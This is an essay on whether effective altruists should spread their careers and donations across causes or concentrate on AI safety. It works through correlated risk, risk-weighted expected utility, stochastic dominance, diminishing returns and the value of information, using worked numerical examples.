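Someone who provides a small share of a cause's money still has reason to consider risk. Donors often reason that because their savings are a tiny part of the money going to a cause, doubling them would do twice as much good, so they should choose the investment with the highest expected return. But as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in 2013, investors with different risky assets can reduce their risk by swapping some of them, so most end up with similar holdings. When one donor loses 10%, the others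 lose about 10% too, and they give less. The cause is then short of money and each remaining dollar does more good, so a donor's losses tend to come when the money would have been most useful.

Suppose a cause has $100 million, at which point one more dollar does one unit of good, and that this marginal good is inversely proportional to the total. An investment is equally likely to double or halve, so a donor who invests $1,000 will have $1,250 on average. If all the other donors hold cash, investing does 1,250 units of good on average, against 1,000 for keeping the cash. But if all the others have made the same investment, a dollar does half a unit of good when the investment doubles and two units when it halves, so the donor's investment does 1,000 units either way. Keeping the $1,000 in cash would do 500 or 2,000 units, an average of 1,250, so even this very small donor should avoid the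 risk.

The economist Philip Trammell has criticised the same "small fish in a big pond" reasoning with the example of a billionaire whose best portfolio is 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and who has 1,000 people each manage $1 million of it. If 999 of them follow the 60/40 rule, the last one shouldn't put everything into stocks just because $1 million is a small part of the total. Having a small share justifies taking more risk only if that risk is independent of the risks everyone else is taking, as part of the risk of founding a company can be.

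How much this matters depends on how quickly a cause's returns fall. An Open Philanthropy staff member replied to Trammell that the organisation estimated that 10% more spending on GiveWell's top charities lowers the value of the next dollar by only 3.8%. With that figure, the risky investment in the example does 1,094 units of good and cash does 1,035, even if every other donor has made the same investment. Trammell objected that the estimate leaves out how rising markets affect other funders and the poor themselves. Christiano thought returns fall slowly enough that altruists should still favour risky investments. So the argument removes one justification for risk neutrality about money, but risk neutrality may still be roughly right.

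In careers, the shared assessment of AI risk takes the place of the stock market. If that assessment is wrong, Nora's work on AI fails together with her friends' work. A crash destroys money before donors can spend it, which makes the remaining money more valuable. But if AI risk turns out to be small, the malaria programme will have exactly as many staff as if the risk had been large, so Nora would save the same number of lives there in either case. The programme may need her more because so many people left for AI, but that would be true even if they were right to leave.

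The comparison works better for skills. Suppose the assessment turns out to be wrong and several hundred people want to switch causes, but their training is useful only in AI safety. The community has then lost something much like money, and someone who already knows how to run a health programme becomes more valuable. Donors can also correct their mistakes more easily, because they can change their investments in an afternoon, while Nora would need years to retrain.

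### The community

The best-known case for treating the community as the unit comes from 80,000 Hours, in an article that dates back to 2017, long before it narrowed its focus to AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* criticises "single-player" thinking, in which each person finds the best option while assuming that everyone else's choices are fixed. It recommends a portfolio approach with three steps:

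1. List the best opportunities open to the whole community.
2. Work out the allocation of people to those opportunities that would do the most good.
3. Ask what one person can do to move the community towards that allocation over the coming years.

The third step can lead people to jobs they would otherwise have ranked second. Suppose Nora would do 10 units of good in the AI job and 8 in the malaria job, while Tom, a programmer, would do 9 in AI and 2 in malaria. If each job has room for one person, the pair do 12 units of good when Nora takes the AI job and 17 when Tom does. Swapping only helps if Tom would get the AI job and want it. 80,000 Hours accepts that many worthwhile swaps won't happen, and suggests treating the community as partly responsive.

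For the second step, it gives a rough estimate of how the community should divide itself even if everyone agreed on the priorities:

| Where people would work | Share |
|---|---|
| The most effective area | 40% |
| The next one or two areas | 23% |
| Research into which causes matter most | 12% |
| Neglected areas that might become top priorities later | 15% |
| Areas with a high chance of success | 10% |

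The estimate is rough, and any of its figures could easily change by ten points or more. The figures assume that every area can absorb similar amounts of extra work, and an area where returns fall faster should get less. If people disagree about priorities, the spread should be wider.

Even so, the figures surprisingly imply that the community has too few people in AI safety, if AI is the most effective area and between a tenth and a fifth of members work on it, as guessed earlier. That would still be true if the target were 30% rather than 40%. On these numbers, a typical new member following the portfolio approach would go into AI, as 80,000 Hours currently advises.

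That could change, though slowly. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 members work on AI, 1,000 people join each year, 70% of them choose AI, and nobody leaves. AI's share would reach 40% in a little over eight years. Funding can also be split across causes differently from people. In a November 2023 tally that Simnegar quotes, 70.4% of the community's funding went to global health, 16.2% to longtermist causes and 5.5% to animal welfare.

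Counting causes can also overstate how diversified the community's work is. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, from October 2025, William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, proposes making the transition to a society with AGI a major focus, but far from the only one. Under his proposal, perhaps 30% or more of the community's teaching material would cover causes other than AI safety, biological risks, animal welfare and global health. This would bring in more topics and probably more kinds of people. But if AGI arrived decades later than expected, much of the work on preparing for it would be premature, whichever cause it belonged to.

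### How good individual choices can hurt a group

The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance, so everyone uses X-rays. But only model-building could have worked, so they have not found the structure.

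If n chemists use X-rays, their chance of success is p₁(1 − e^(−kn)). It rises quickly with the first few chemists and levels off at p₁, the most that any number of people could get out of the method. The constant k sets how quickly it rises. Model-building follows the same formula, with p₂ in place of p₁ and the remaining N − n chemists. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so the group's chance is the sum of the two. It is highest when

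n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With 100 chemists, and illustrative values of 0.5 for p₁, 0.3 for p₂ and 0.05 for k, the results are:

| How the chemists choose | X-rays | Models | Group's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize for the discovery | 66 | 34 | 73% |
| The best split for the group | 55 | 45 | 74% |

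The prize-seekers do well because each chemist using the successful method has an equal chance of winning. A crowded method is less attractive to them, so some switch to model-building out of self-interest.

Kitcher's formula doesn't always favour a split. If k were 0.005, the X-ray method would still be far from its maximum chance of success with all 100 chemists using it, so they should all use it. The model fits researchers with rival approaches to AI safety better than people choosing between AI safety and malaria, because the chemists need only one method to succeed, whereas success in one cause doesn't make the other unnecessary.

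The chemists who all used X-rays considered which method was more likely to work, not how much one more person would add to it, so they weren't maximising expected value either. When 99 chemists are using X-rays, the hundredth would add about 85 times as much to the group's chance of success by working on models as by joining them.

Greaves defends this kind of individual reasoning in *Doing good together*, a talk with the same title as the 80,000 Hours article. In her example, a supermarket orders chickens 25 at a time. As with the earlier example of the group that can't open until it has ten staff, a small chance of a large effect is enough to make one person's choice matter. Greaves still thinks people should coordinate by talking to each other and making joint plans.

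Even people who reason well individually need good information about what others are doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists who each chose between an easy project and a hard one according to how much they would add. When they could all see each other's choices, most worked on the hard project, which was best for the group. When each could see only those within 12 units, about half the distance needed to see everyone, most chose the easy one. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the hard project. This is probably because the scientists saw only a few of the people on the easy project and thought it had more room than it did.

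If most of Nora's friends work on AI, she may think the whole community does. Out-of-date staff counts could instead lead her to underestimate how many people work on it.

Knowing what everyone does creates another problem if members disagree about what the community should do. In Simnegar's main example, Alice is one of ten managers who each control $1 million of a shared fund. She wants the fund to be 70% stocks and 30% bonds, but the other nine are buying only stocks. Alice should put her whole $1 million into bonds, even though she prefers stocks. By the same logic, someone who thinks AI is the top cause should work on another one if the community already has too many people in AI.

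One commenter replied with the example of a fund run by 100 managers, half of whom want only stocks while the other half want an even split between stocks and bonds. If they all invest their own share as they think best, the fund will be 75% stocks. If those who want an even split put their whole share into bonds to compensate, the fund will be 50% stocks, giving them exactly what they wanted and overriding the others' preference. Managers would also have a reason to hide their plans. Simnegar agreed that the community shouldn't take this kind of strategy too far. The incentive to hide plans is a serious problem for the portfolio approach, which relies on people being honest about where they intend to work.

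### The world

Stopping the count at the edge of the community seems arbitrary, as several commenters told Simnegar. One asked why the Gates Foundation shouldn't count. The same commenter had considered work on protecting democracy, a large, well-funded field worldwide that hardly anyone in the community works in. Another pointed out that members already favour malaria nets over local charities because the rest of the world underfunds nets, and saw no reason to treat other members' choices differently.

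If the world's portfolio is the one to balance, a community that put everyone into AI might still make it more balanced. Suppose a million people work on health and poverty in poor countries, which is surely an underestimate, and 3,000 work on AI safety. If 8,500 members of the community moved from the first group to the second, AI safety's share of the total would rise from 0.3% to about 1.1%. Even if AI safety had started with 30,000 people, its share before anyone moved would have been only about 3%.

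Looking at the world's portfolio gives a strong reply to the worry about correlated error. The community's members would succeed or fail together, but most of the people fighting disease and poverty would carry on as before. This reply should also appeal to cautious people, because a risk-averse altruist can hedge bets that others have made, as Buchak argues, and most of the world is in effect betting that AI will turn out fine.

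But this view assumes that other people will keep doing the work the community leaves, and in global health they are doing less of it. Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) quotes a preliminary estimate that health aid fell by more than a fifth in 2025, to $39.1 billion, its lowest level in over 15 years. OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) forecasts that total aid from the main donor countries will fall by another 6.9% this year, with the deepest cuts in health. Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom made this year's largest cut in health aid, while Japan gave more. Governments make these decisions for their own reasons and have no obligation to spend more when effective altruists leave.

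Still, $39.1 billion is a lot of money, and the cuts may not change Nora's decision much. If returns to health aid diminished at the rate Open Philanthropy estimated for GiveWell's top charities, a cut of a fifth would make the next dollar only about 9% more valuable. If the next dollar's value were inversely proportional to spending, the increase would be 25%. Either increase could still matter to Nora, who thought the AI job was only slightly better, but not to someone who thought it was ten times better.

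Outsiders also differ from the community in what they fund. Center for Global Development's *It's Time for Health Aid to Refocus on the Poorest Countries* reports that the share of health aid going to low-income countries has fallen from nearly 70% in the early 2000s to below 40% now, and argues that money can achieve more there than elsewhere. Much of the community's contribution has been to find the most cost-effective programmes and persuade donors to pay for them. If Nora turned down the malaria programme, it could probably hire another doctor, but a researcher who can tell whether the programme deserves the money, or a donor who acts on that judgement, would be harder to replace.

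Some causes have few outsiders to rely on. One of Simnegar's critics noted that the community's largest funder provides a relatively large share of animal welfare funding, so its decisions change the value of other people's donations more there than in global health. Simnegar thought donations might be especially effective in areas the funder was leaving, including work on invertebrates and wild animals. If someone in Nora's position were choosing between AI safety and the welfare of farmed shrimp, counting people outside the community would probably add few to the shrimp side.

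## Whether altruists may be averse to risk

Diminishing returns are one reason to balance the community's portfolio, and risk aversion could be another. Perhaps a fairly reliable total impact is better than an unreliable one that is slightly higher on average. In that case, it is bad in itself that hundreds of people who depend on the same assessment of AI risk would all fail together.

### Two reasons to refuse a gamble

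Suppose 40 people are trapped. A rescue team can save 18 of them for certain, or try a plan with an even chance of saving 4 or 36. The risky plan saves 20 on average.

The safe plan could be justified if each extra life saved adds less value than the one before. If the value of a rescue were the square root of the number saved, the safe plan would be worth about 4.2 and the risky plan 4. But as in the earlier comparison with investors, diminishing value fits money better than lives.

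The other way, aversion to risk in the good itself, is to count every life equally but care more about what happens if the plan goes badly than if it goes well. The linearity premise of the expected-value argument rules out both ways, so people can reject that premise and still count every life equally.

Standard decision theory allows more caution than people often assume. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) points out that the usual axioms only require people to maximise the expected value of some function that rises with the number of lives saved, not the expected number itself. The function can curve as sharply as they like, so the axioms even permit someone to prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Almost everyone would call that preference unreasonable, so the argument has to be about which attitudes to risk are reasonable for someone trying to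 help others.

### Buchak's rule

Buchak defends the second kind of caution with a rule called risk-weighted expected utility. It works as follows:

1. List the possible results from worst to best.
2. Count the worst result in full, because the person will get at least that much.
3. For each step up to a better result, find the probability p of doing at least that well, and replace it with a weight r(p).
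4. Multiply each step by its weight and add everything up.

In symbols,

score = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the good done in the worst case, u₂ in the next worst and so on, and p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂. The risk function r is 0 when p is 0, 1 when p is 1, and never decreases as p rises. If r(p) = p, the score is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%, and a 10% chance gets 1%. With this function, the score is also the average result of running the gamble twice, independently, and keeping the worse outcome.

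A person who uses the rule isn't mistaken about the odds. In a 2019 lecture at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Buchak described the risk function as a trade-off between prudence (making sure that things don't go too badly) and venturesomeness (keeping some chance that they go very well). Both can go too far. Someone with no venturesomeness would never cross a street, and someone with no prudence might jump out of a plane with a homemade parachute.

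Her example of the donor with $200 and two charities shows what the rule implies for diversification. Each $100 does either one or two units of good. Suppose now that both charities have even odds of the better result, the world without the gift counts as zero, and r(p) = p².

| Gift | Possible results | Expected utility | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 to one charity | 2 or 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
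| $100 to each, and they always succeed or fail together | 2 or 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| $100 to each, and their successes are independent | 2, 3 or 4 | 3 | 2.625 |
| $100 to each, and exactly one succeeds | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With independent charities, the donor is certain to get at least 2, has a 75% chance of getting at least 3, and has a 25% chance of getting 4. The score is therefore 2 + 0.75² + 0.25² = 2.625.

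A risk-averse donor would accept somewhat less expected good in return for the lower risk of splitting. If charity B's chance of the better result fell from 50% to 40%, the donor would still prefer splitting to giving everything to A. The break-even point is about 37%, where splitting does about 4.5% less good in expectation.

But most of the benefit disappears when the charities' results are strongly correlated. The three AI safety projects in an earlier example, which all needed AI companies to stay open to outside methods, had a correlation of about 0.67. With that correlation, an even split between two charities scores 2.51. A risk-averse person who spreads their work over several AI safety projects may therefore reduce their risk very little.

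### When everyone else has backed the same charity

The results in the table assume that nothing else in the world is uncertain. Buchak gives three situations in which even a risk-averse donor may do better not to split:

- One charity insures against a danger that already exists. If a disease may or may not be present, and A's vitamins protect people against it while B's only make healthy people healthier, the donor should give everything to A.
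- The rest of the world is so uncertain, in a particular way, that the option with the higher expected value is better for risk-averse people too. This is Tarsney's result.
- Everyone else is giving to A. The donor should then give everything to B, to hedge "our" bet.

The third situation matters most for a community. Suppose other donors have already given $200 to A, and the two charities' successes are independent. Counting everyone's money, another $200 to A brings the score to 5, an even split to 5.125, and $200 to B to 5.25. The expected total is 6 in each case. Splitting one's own gift only partly corrects the imbalance, because the group's combined giving still favors A.

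Nora, the young doctor with two job offers, is in a similar position if she wants to reduce the risk in the community's total impact. Suppose the shared assessment is equally likely to be right or wrong, and her AI job does 20 units of good if it is right and none if it is wrong. The AI job's expected value is still 10 units, and the malaria job still does 8. She also gets a third offer, from a campaign for farmed animals. That job is equally likely to do 18 units of good or none, depending on factors unrelated to AI.

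If only her own work were uncertain, r(p) = p² would give the AI job a score of 5 and the campaign 4.5. If hundreds of members already have AI jobs that depend on the same assessment, the AI job still adds 5 to the community's score, but the campaign adds 6.75 and now ranks higher. The malaria job adds 8 in both situations and beats the other two. So a crowd in AI safety strengthens the case for risky work of a different kind, but a risk-averse person would have had a reason to prefer the reliable malaria job whatever other people chose.

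These results depend heavily on how risk averse Nora is. With a milder function, r(p) = p^1.2, the AI job would add about 8.7, more than the malaria job. Buchak's theory permits both functions, so it can show that hedging is reasonable but not how much a community should hedge.

### Caution on behalf of other people

Snowden argues that people may be risk averse for themselves but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. In the example of the 40 trapped people, if each is equally likely to be among those saved, the safe plan gives everyone a 45% chance of survival and the risky plan gives everyone 50%. All 40, even the most cautious, would prefer the risky plan, because each will either live or die and it gives them a better chance of living. A team that chose the safe plan would make the total number saved more certain, which matters to none of the 40 individually.

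This seems a strong objection when an act affects the same people however it turns out. It is harder to apply to a choice between malaria and AI, because the two causes may help different people. A risk-averse altruist must then either add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and apply caution to the totals, or work out each person's prospects first and add those up. Buchak credits Snowden with noticing this problem.

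Other philosophers argue that respect for the people affected supports almost the opposite conclusion. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) discusses the view that we should adopt those people's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume they are cautious. Buchak also expects many ways of choosing a risk attitude to lead to some caution, because so many givers and recipients are cautious.

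Zhao's reply in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* doesn't depend on whose attitude to risk counts. Zhao argues that each moral decision is part of a long series, and that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximize expected value throughout the series. Suppose someone can either do one unit of good for certain or take an even chance of doing three units or nothing. With r(p) = p², a single gamble scores 0.75, so the safe option, which scores 1, is better. But 100 independent gambles do about 150 units of good, give or take 15, and score about 141, while always choosing the safe option scores 100.

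Correlated error weakens this reply. If all 100 gambles depend on the same coin toss, they produce either 300 units or nothing, and the score is only 75. Hundreds of careers that depend on one assessment of AI risk are closer to that single toss than to the unrelated moral decisions a person makes in a lifetime, which may well be numerous enough for luck to average out. Zhao's argument is therefore least convincing for these careers, even though the community would most like to apply it to them.

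### When the rest of the world is uncertain

Tarsney's result relies on the nearly universally accepted principle that people should take a stochastically dominant option, however cautious they are. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of good, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Buchak's rule satisfies this principle.

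A gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death has a better chance of a gain than doing nothing, but a worse chance of avoiding a loss. Considered alone, neither option dominates. But someone who cares about the total value in the world is also uncertain about everything else in it. For any given level of total value, the gamble brings the world up to that level if it succeeds and everything else falls short by no more than two lives. It brings the world below that level if it fails and everything else was above by less than one life. When the rest of the world is very uncertain, such a shortfall is about twice as likely as such a surplus, so the gamble improves the chance of reaching the level. This is true of every level, so the gamble dominates doing nothing.

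This works only if the uncertainty about the rest of the world is wide compared with the stakes and extreme values don't become unlikely too quickly. Modest uncertainty is enough for ordinary gambles. In Tarsney's example, there is a 95% chance that the value of the rest of the world is within 500 lives of the central estimate. A gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death, some chance of saving two people, and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is positive when the chance of saving two people is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing when that chance is above about 25.2%.

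If the gamble could save 2,000 people instead of two, its expected value would be positive at any probability of success above 0.025%, but it would dominate only above about 0.3%, a threshold 12 times as high. It is therefore much harder to show that people are required to take tiny chances of enormous benefits. In a later version of *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney compares saving 100 people for certain with cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one in a billion. Cutting the risk is likely to dominate if the middle half of the possible values for the rest of the world spans well over 100 billion lives. If the reduction were only one in 10³⁰, choosing to save the 100 people would be much easier to defend.

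A career in AI safety may not be that much of a long shot. In the invented example near the start, one more researcher has a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a million people, while a charity job saves 30 people for certain. If the middle half of the possible outcomes for the rest of the world spanned a billion lives, with tails of the kind Tarsney uses, the research job would dominate.

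However, the result assumes that the value of everything else is independent of how the person's own choice turns out. Nora's AI work would fail in the same circumstances as her friends' work, so their results aren't part of that independent background. She would have to include the community's whole bet on AI in the stakes, and the remaining uncertainty would have to be wide compared with that. It might be, because nobody knows how large the universe is or how many beings live in it, which is Tarsney's main reason for expecting so much uncertainty. But it would be strange if whether to hedge a bet on AI depended on the population of distant galaxies, and readers who find this hard to accept have some reason to doubt that dominance settles the matter.

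Tarsney thinks the argument partly extends to people who care only about a smaller group, such as their own country. Buchak notes that the uncertainty is smaller for someone focused on one cause or place, and that everyone's combined donations could be large enough to outweigh it. The result therefore supports something close to risk neutrality for one person choosing one career, but is less helpful to a community deciding what all its members should do.

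### Better outcomes or a bigger personal difference

An altruist can be averse to bad outcomes for the world, or to the possibility that their own work achieves nothing. These attitudes are easy to confuse, and they can justify opposite career choices.

Buchak compares three kinds of programme with the same expected value. In a version of her example with the probabilities filled in, the world has a 10% chance of a disaster worth −100, a 10% chance of a wonderful outcome worth 100, and an 80% chance of something in between worth 0. Existential insurance cuts the chance of the disaster to 9%. A steady programme, such as one that hands out bed nets, adds 1.25 units of good in the middle case. An existential lottery ticket, such as a project to colonise Mars, raises the chance of the wonderful outcome to 11%. With r(p) = p², the three compare as follows:

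| Programme | Expected gain | Gain if averse to bad outcomes for the world | Score if averse to making no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | 1 | 1.81 | 0.01 |
| Steady programme | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 1 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The insurance does well in the third column because it helps in the worst case, which gets the most weight. It does badly in the last column because there is a 99% chance that it changes nothing. AI safety work that prevents a catastrophe is insurance of this kind, so it appeals to people who want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world but not to those who want to avoid having made no difference themselves. Hilary Greaves, one of the philosophers who developed the distinction, told 80,000 Hours that people who want to be certain of making a difference shouldn't work on extinction risk, since the chance that their contribution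 changes the outcome is minuscule.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that the second attitude isn't purely benevolent. In one of their examples, the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and, say, 25 on tails. A leaves the world at 20 or 10, while B leaves it at 10 or 25, so B is clearly better for the world. But someone who is averse to making no difference may choose A, because it is certain to achieve something. With r(p) = p², the difference made scores 10 for A and 6.25 for B.

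The same attitude can lead a group to a worse result. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one succeeds. If both choose the risky project, they save four lives for certain. If each wants to be sure of saving someone, both choose the safe project, and they save the same four lives but also do the harm twice. A community whose members all hedge their own careers could make this mistake without anyone noticing. But the example depends on one risky project succeeding when the other fails. If the two succeeded or failed together, as AI careers might, the pair would save eight lives or none, and caution about the total could also favour the safe projects.

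Greaves and colleagues don't claim that caring about making a difference is always wrong. *Better difference-making views*, a forum post, suggests ways to repair the attitude. One way is to sort each option's results from worst to best before comparing them with the results of doing nothing. In the coin example, A would then add 10 to both the worse and the better result, while B would add 10 to the worse and 15 to the better, so B would win. This fixes the example but wouldn't help AI safety work much, because the insurance in the table would still make no difference in 99% of cases and its score would still be 0.01.

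The distinction also changes what hedging "our" bet means, because the shared assessment of AI risk can be wrong in different ways. If AI turns out to be much less dangerous than members thought, their work will have achieved little, but the world will be fine. The money will have been wasted only in the way that an insurance premium is wasted on a house that never burns down. Someone who is cautious about the world has little reason to hedge against that, though they might do it to protect the community's record. If AI is as dangerous as members thought but their work can't reduce the danger, the work will have failed when it was needed. Work that helps people even in that case is a much better hedge for someone who cares about the worst outcomes.

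The insurance argument is less secure than the table suggests, because the table assumes that people know how much the insurance reduces the chance of disaster, and nobody knows this for AI. Suppose the reduction could be anything from zero to two percentage points. Some people dislike unknown probabilities as well as known risks, and Buchak models them by giving extra weight to the most pessimistic estimate. If zero gets three quarters of the weight and two points gets a quarter, the insurance is worth 0.5 to someone who is otherwise risk neutral, compared with 1 for the steady malaria programme. If that person is also risk-averse, with r(p) = p², the insurance is worth 0.91, which is still less than 1. A risk-averse person who also distrusts the estimates might therefore reasonably choose the malaria programme.

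The other complication is that preventing extinction may not prevent the worst outcome. Mogensen discusses an argument that risk aversion makes preventing extinction less desirable, because a surviving humanity faces serious risks. If survival had a 70% chance of being worth 100 and a 30% chance of being worth −100, its expected value would be 40, but its risk-weighted value with r(p) = p² would be −2, slightly worse than extinction at 0. Many people would take that as a reason to reject such a steep risk function. This complication matters less for AI safety work that also improves the futures in which humanity survives.

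### What members say about risk

The 2024 EA Survey asked members whether they endorsed being roughly risk neutral, even if this made it more likely that they would have no impact at all. The average response was neutral, with most answers near the middle, and it had barely changed since 2022. So most members don't share the extreme risk neutrality that Sam Bankman-Fried professed. They were somewhat more comfortable supporting interventions with a low probability of success but a high impact.

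Respondents who endorsed risk neutrality tended to rate AI risk as a higher priority and global health and climate change as lower priorities. The association was moderate, and it doesn't show whether people chose AI because they were risk neutral or became comfortable with risk after choosing AI.

The wording of the question probably matters too. Because the question mentions the chance of having no impact, it mostly measures how people feel about making no difference themselves, and aversion to that risk counts against AI safety work. Someone who worked on AI because they were terrified of the worst outcomes for the world could agree with the statement and look risk neutral in the results.

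## Reasons to spread out that do not depend on risk aversion

A risk-neutral person can still want the community to spread out. A community spread across several causes may do more good on average if returns fall as more people join a cause, if a few people working on other causes could discover something better, or if abandoned causes take years to rebuild. Many people add that the favourite cause has probably been overrated, but this is a weaker reason than it sounds.

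### Diminishing returns

Suppose AI safety work has a weight of 10 if the shared assessment of AI risk is right and 0 if it is wrong, while another cause has a weight of 1 either way. Let p be the probability that the assessment is right and a the share of the community working on AI. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of the people in a cause adds the same amount of good, and

expected total = 10p ln(a) + ln(1 − a) + a constant that depends on the community's size

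One more person then adds good in proportion to 10p/a in AI and 1/(1 − a) in the other cause. The total is highest when the two are equal:

a = 10p / (10p + 1)

So each cause's best share is proportional to its expected weight. If returns are linear instead, the total is proportional to 10pa + (1 − a), so everyone should work on AI if p is above 0.1 and nobody should if it is below.

A third possibility comes from *Worldview Diversification* (2016), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky guessed that in causes like farm animal welfare and AI risk, once a funder was giving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. If adding people has the same diminishing returns as adding money, the good done is proportional to the number of people raised to the power 0.3.

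| Probability that the assessment is right | AI's best share, logarithmic returns | AI's best share, Karnofsky's guess | AI's best share, linear returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 73% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 33% | 27% | 0% |

The spread in the table would be the same without uncertainty about AI, because a cause with a certain weight of 2 would get the same share as one with a 20% chance of a weight of 10. This point came up in *Post on maximizing EV by diversifying w/ declining marginal returns and uncertainty*, a 2021 forum thread started by Alexander Berger. One commenter shared a rule of thumb from Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress. It says that if returns are logarithmic and most of the impact will come from whichever project turns out best, resources should be divided roughly in proportion to each project's chance of being the best. Another commenter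 replied that this is false under one reasonable reading. If the expected returns to each project are known and depend only on its own funding, they are all anyone needs to decide how to divide the resources.

The example supports the second commenter. At p = 0.6 the rule of thumb would put 60% of people in AI instead of 86%, and at p = 0.05 it would put 5% there instead of 33%. The rule works when all projects would be equally valuable if they turned out to be the best, and worthless otherwise, but AI safety's appeal is that it could be worth much more than the others.

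The logarithmic formula also fails for tiny causes. It makes the first person in any cause infinitely valuable, which implies that the community should send someone to every cause with any expected value at all.

It is unclear how steeply returns diminish in AI safety, and there is little evidence. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports a blogger's survey of readers with experience in AI alignment, who compared the value of different goods. Across fifty usable responses, the median value of one extra technical researcher was equal to that of giving $125,000 to a good grantmaker. A commenter connected with MATS, a training programme for such researchers, said that even $100,000 was four or five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort. That would suggest the field still had room for many more researchers.

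Another commenter objected that the survey asked about a typical graduate, while extra money pays for the marginal one, who is worse. Most participants have also spent dozens to hundreds of hours preparing, at someone's expense. The reply was that mentors look for different things and rarely compete for the same applicants, and that the latest cohort was the largest and most skilled so far. This is a reasonable point about one programme at one size, but it doesn't show how the value of an additional graduate changes as the field grows.

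Coefficient Giving's staff write in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that they can typically point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, their largest funding partner. This could mean that Good Ventures has already funded many of its best options. But part of the gap exists because Good Ventures is badly placed to support some organisations, which has little to do with how crowded the field is. Logarithmic returns are therefore an assumption made for convenience, and AI's best share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower than the table suggests.

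### Karnofsky's ten options

Karnofsky uses the word "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. He imagines a funder choosing between ten of them, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. Let X be the good that a tenth of the budget would do in an ordinary option. An even split does 5X in the best option and X in each of the other nine, or 14X in total. Putting everything into the best option gives it ten times the money but only doubles the good it does, to 10X. Spreading out therefore does 40% more good, even though the funder knows which option is best.

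The funder could do better than an even split. If returns follow the same curve throughout, the best split gives about 53% to the favourite and 5% to each of the others, and achieves 15.7X. If the favourite were more than nine times as good as the others, giving it everything would beat an even split. At 100 times as good, the best split would give it about 99%. Karnofsky accepts this limit and says the argument holds only for options with reasonably similar expected value. It is therefore of little use to someone who thinks AI safety work is orders of magnitude better than anything else.

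He also thinks the case for spreading out gets stronger when estimates contain hidden mistakes. In a footnote to *Worldview diversification*, one option is really worth 1,000X and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which. Splitting evenly yields at least 1,008X, because the split is certain to include the 1,000X option, while backing the apparent favourite yields about 208X on average.

This argument depends on diminishing returns as well as uncertainty. If ten times the money did ten times the good, backing the favourite would do 1,040X on average and the even split about 1,011X. The favourite has only a one in ten chance of being the jackpot, but it would get ten times as much money as it would under the even split.

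Karnofsky meant the argument for large funders and didn't think it made sense for someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* applies it to careers anyway, partly because its author had come to doubt whether reducing extinction risk does good at all. One commenter objected that someone who has no idea whether a cause does good or harm has no reason to give it even partial support. That seems right, and Karnofsky's calculations don't answer the objection, because they require every option to have a positive expected value.

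Coefficient Giving still spreads its money, but no longer mainly because of diminishing returns. Its *Worldview Diversification* says the most compelling reason is moral disagreement, because there may be no common scale for comparing the relief of animal suffering with the protection of the distant future. A commenter in Berger's thread had noticed that these justifications are very different, since the argument from diminishing returns requires causes to be comparable and the moral argument requires that they are not. The moral argument would still hold however wrong people were about AI timelines. But anyone who accepts it gives up on calculating how much good a given split does, and Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its approach will not maximise impact by any single standard.

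### The value of finding out

Sending a few people to a cause that is probably worse can be worthwhile, because everyone else can follow if that cause turns out to be better.

Suppose a community of 1,000 people has 30 years of work ahead. A year of AI work does 1 unit of good. Another cause has a 2% chance of doing 3 units per year of work and otherwise does 0.5, so its average is 0.55. Returns are linear. Twenty people spend five years in the other cause and learn for certain whether it does 3 units or 0.5.

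- The cost is 20 people × 5 years × 0.45 units, or 45 units.
- The expected gain is a 2% chance that 1,000 people do 2 extra units a year for the remaining 25 years, or 1,000 units.

Someone who kept the discovery to themselves would give up 2.25 units and gain 1, so the same experiment wouldn't be worthwhile for them. It is worthwhile only because other people can act on the result.

This example supports sending a small group of scouts, not spreading people evenly. A hundred scouts would give up 225 units and learn the same thing. The gain also depends on people being willing and able to move. If only 45 people in total could use the discovery, the gain would just offset the loss.

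Scouts can be wrong, too, and even a small error rate matters a lot when the discovery is unlikely. If they have a 5% chance of reporting the wrong answer, the gain drops from 1,000 units to about 340, because most favourable reports are false alarms. With a 10% chance of error, the community should ignore a favourable report, so scouting has no benefit.

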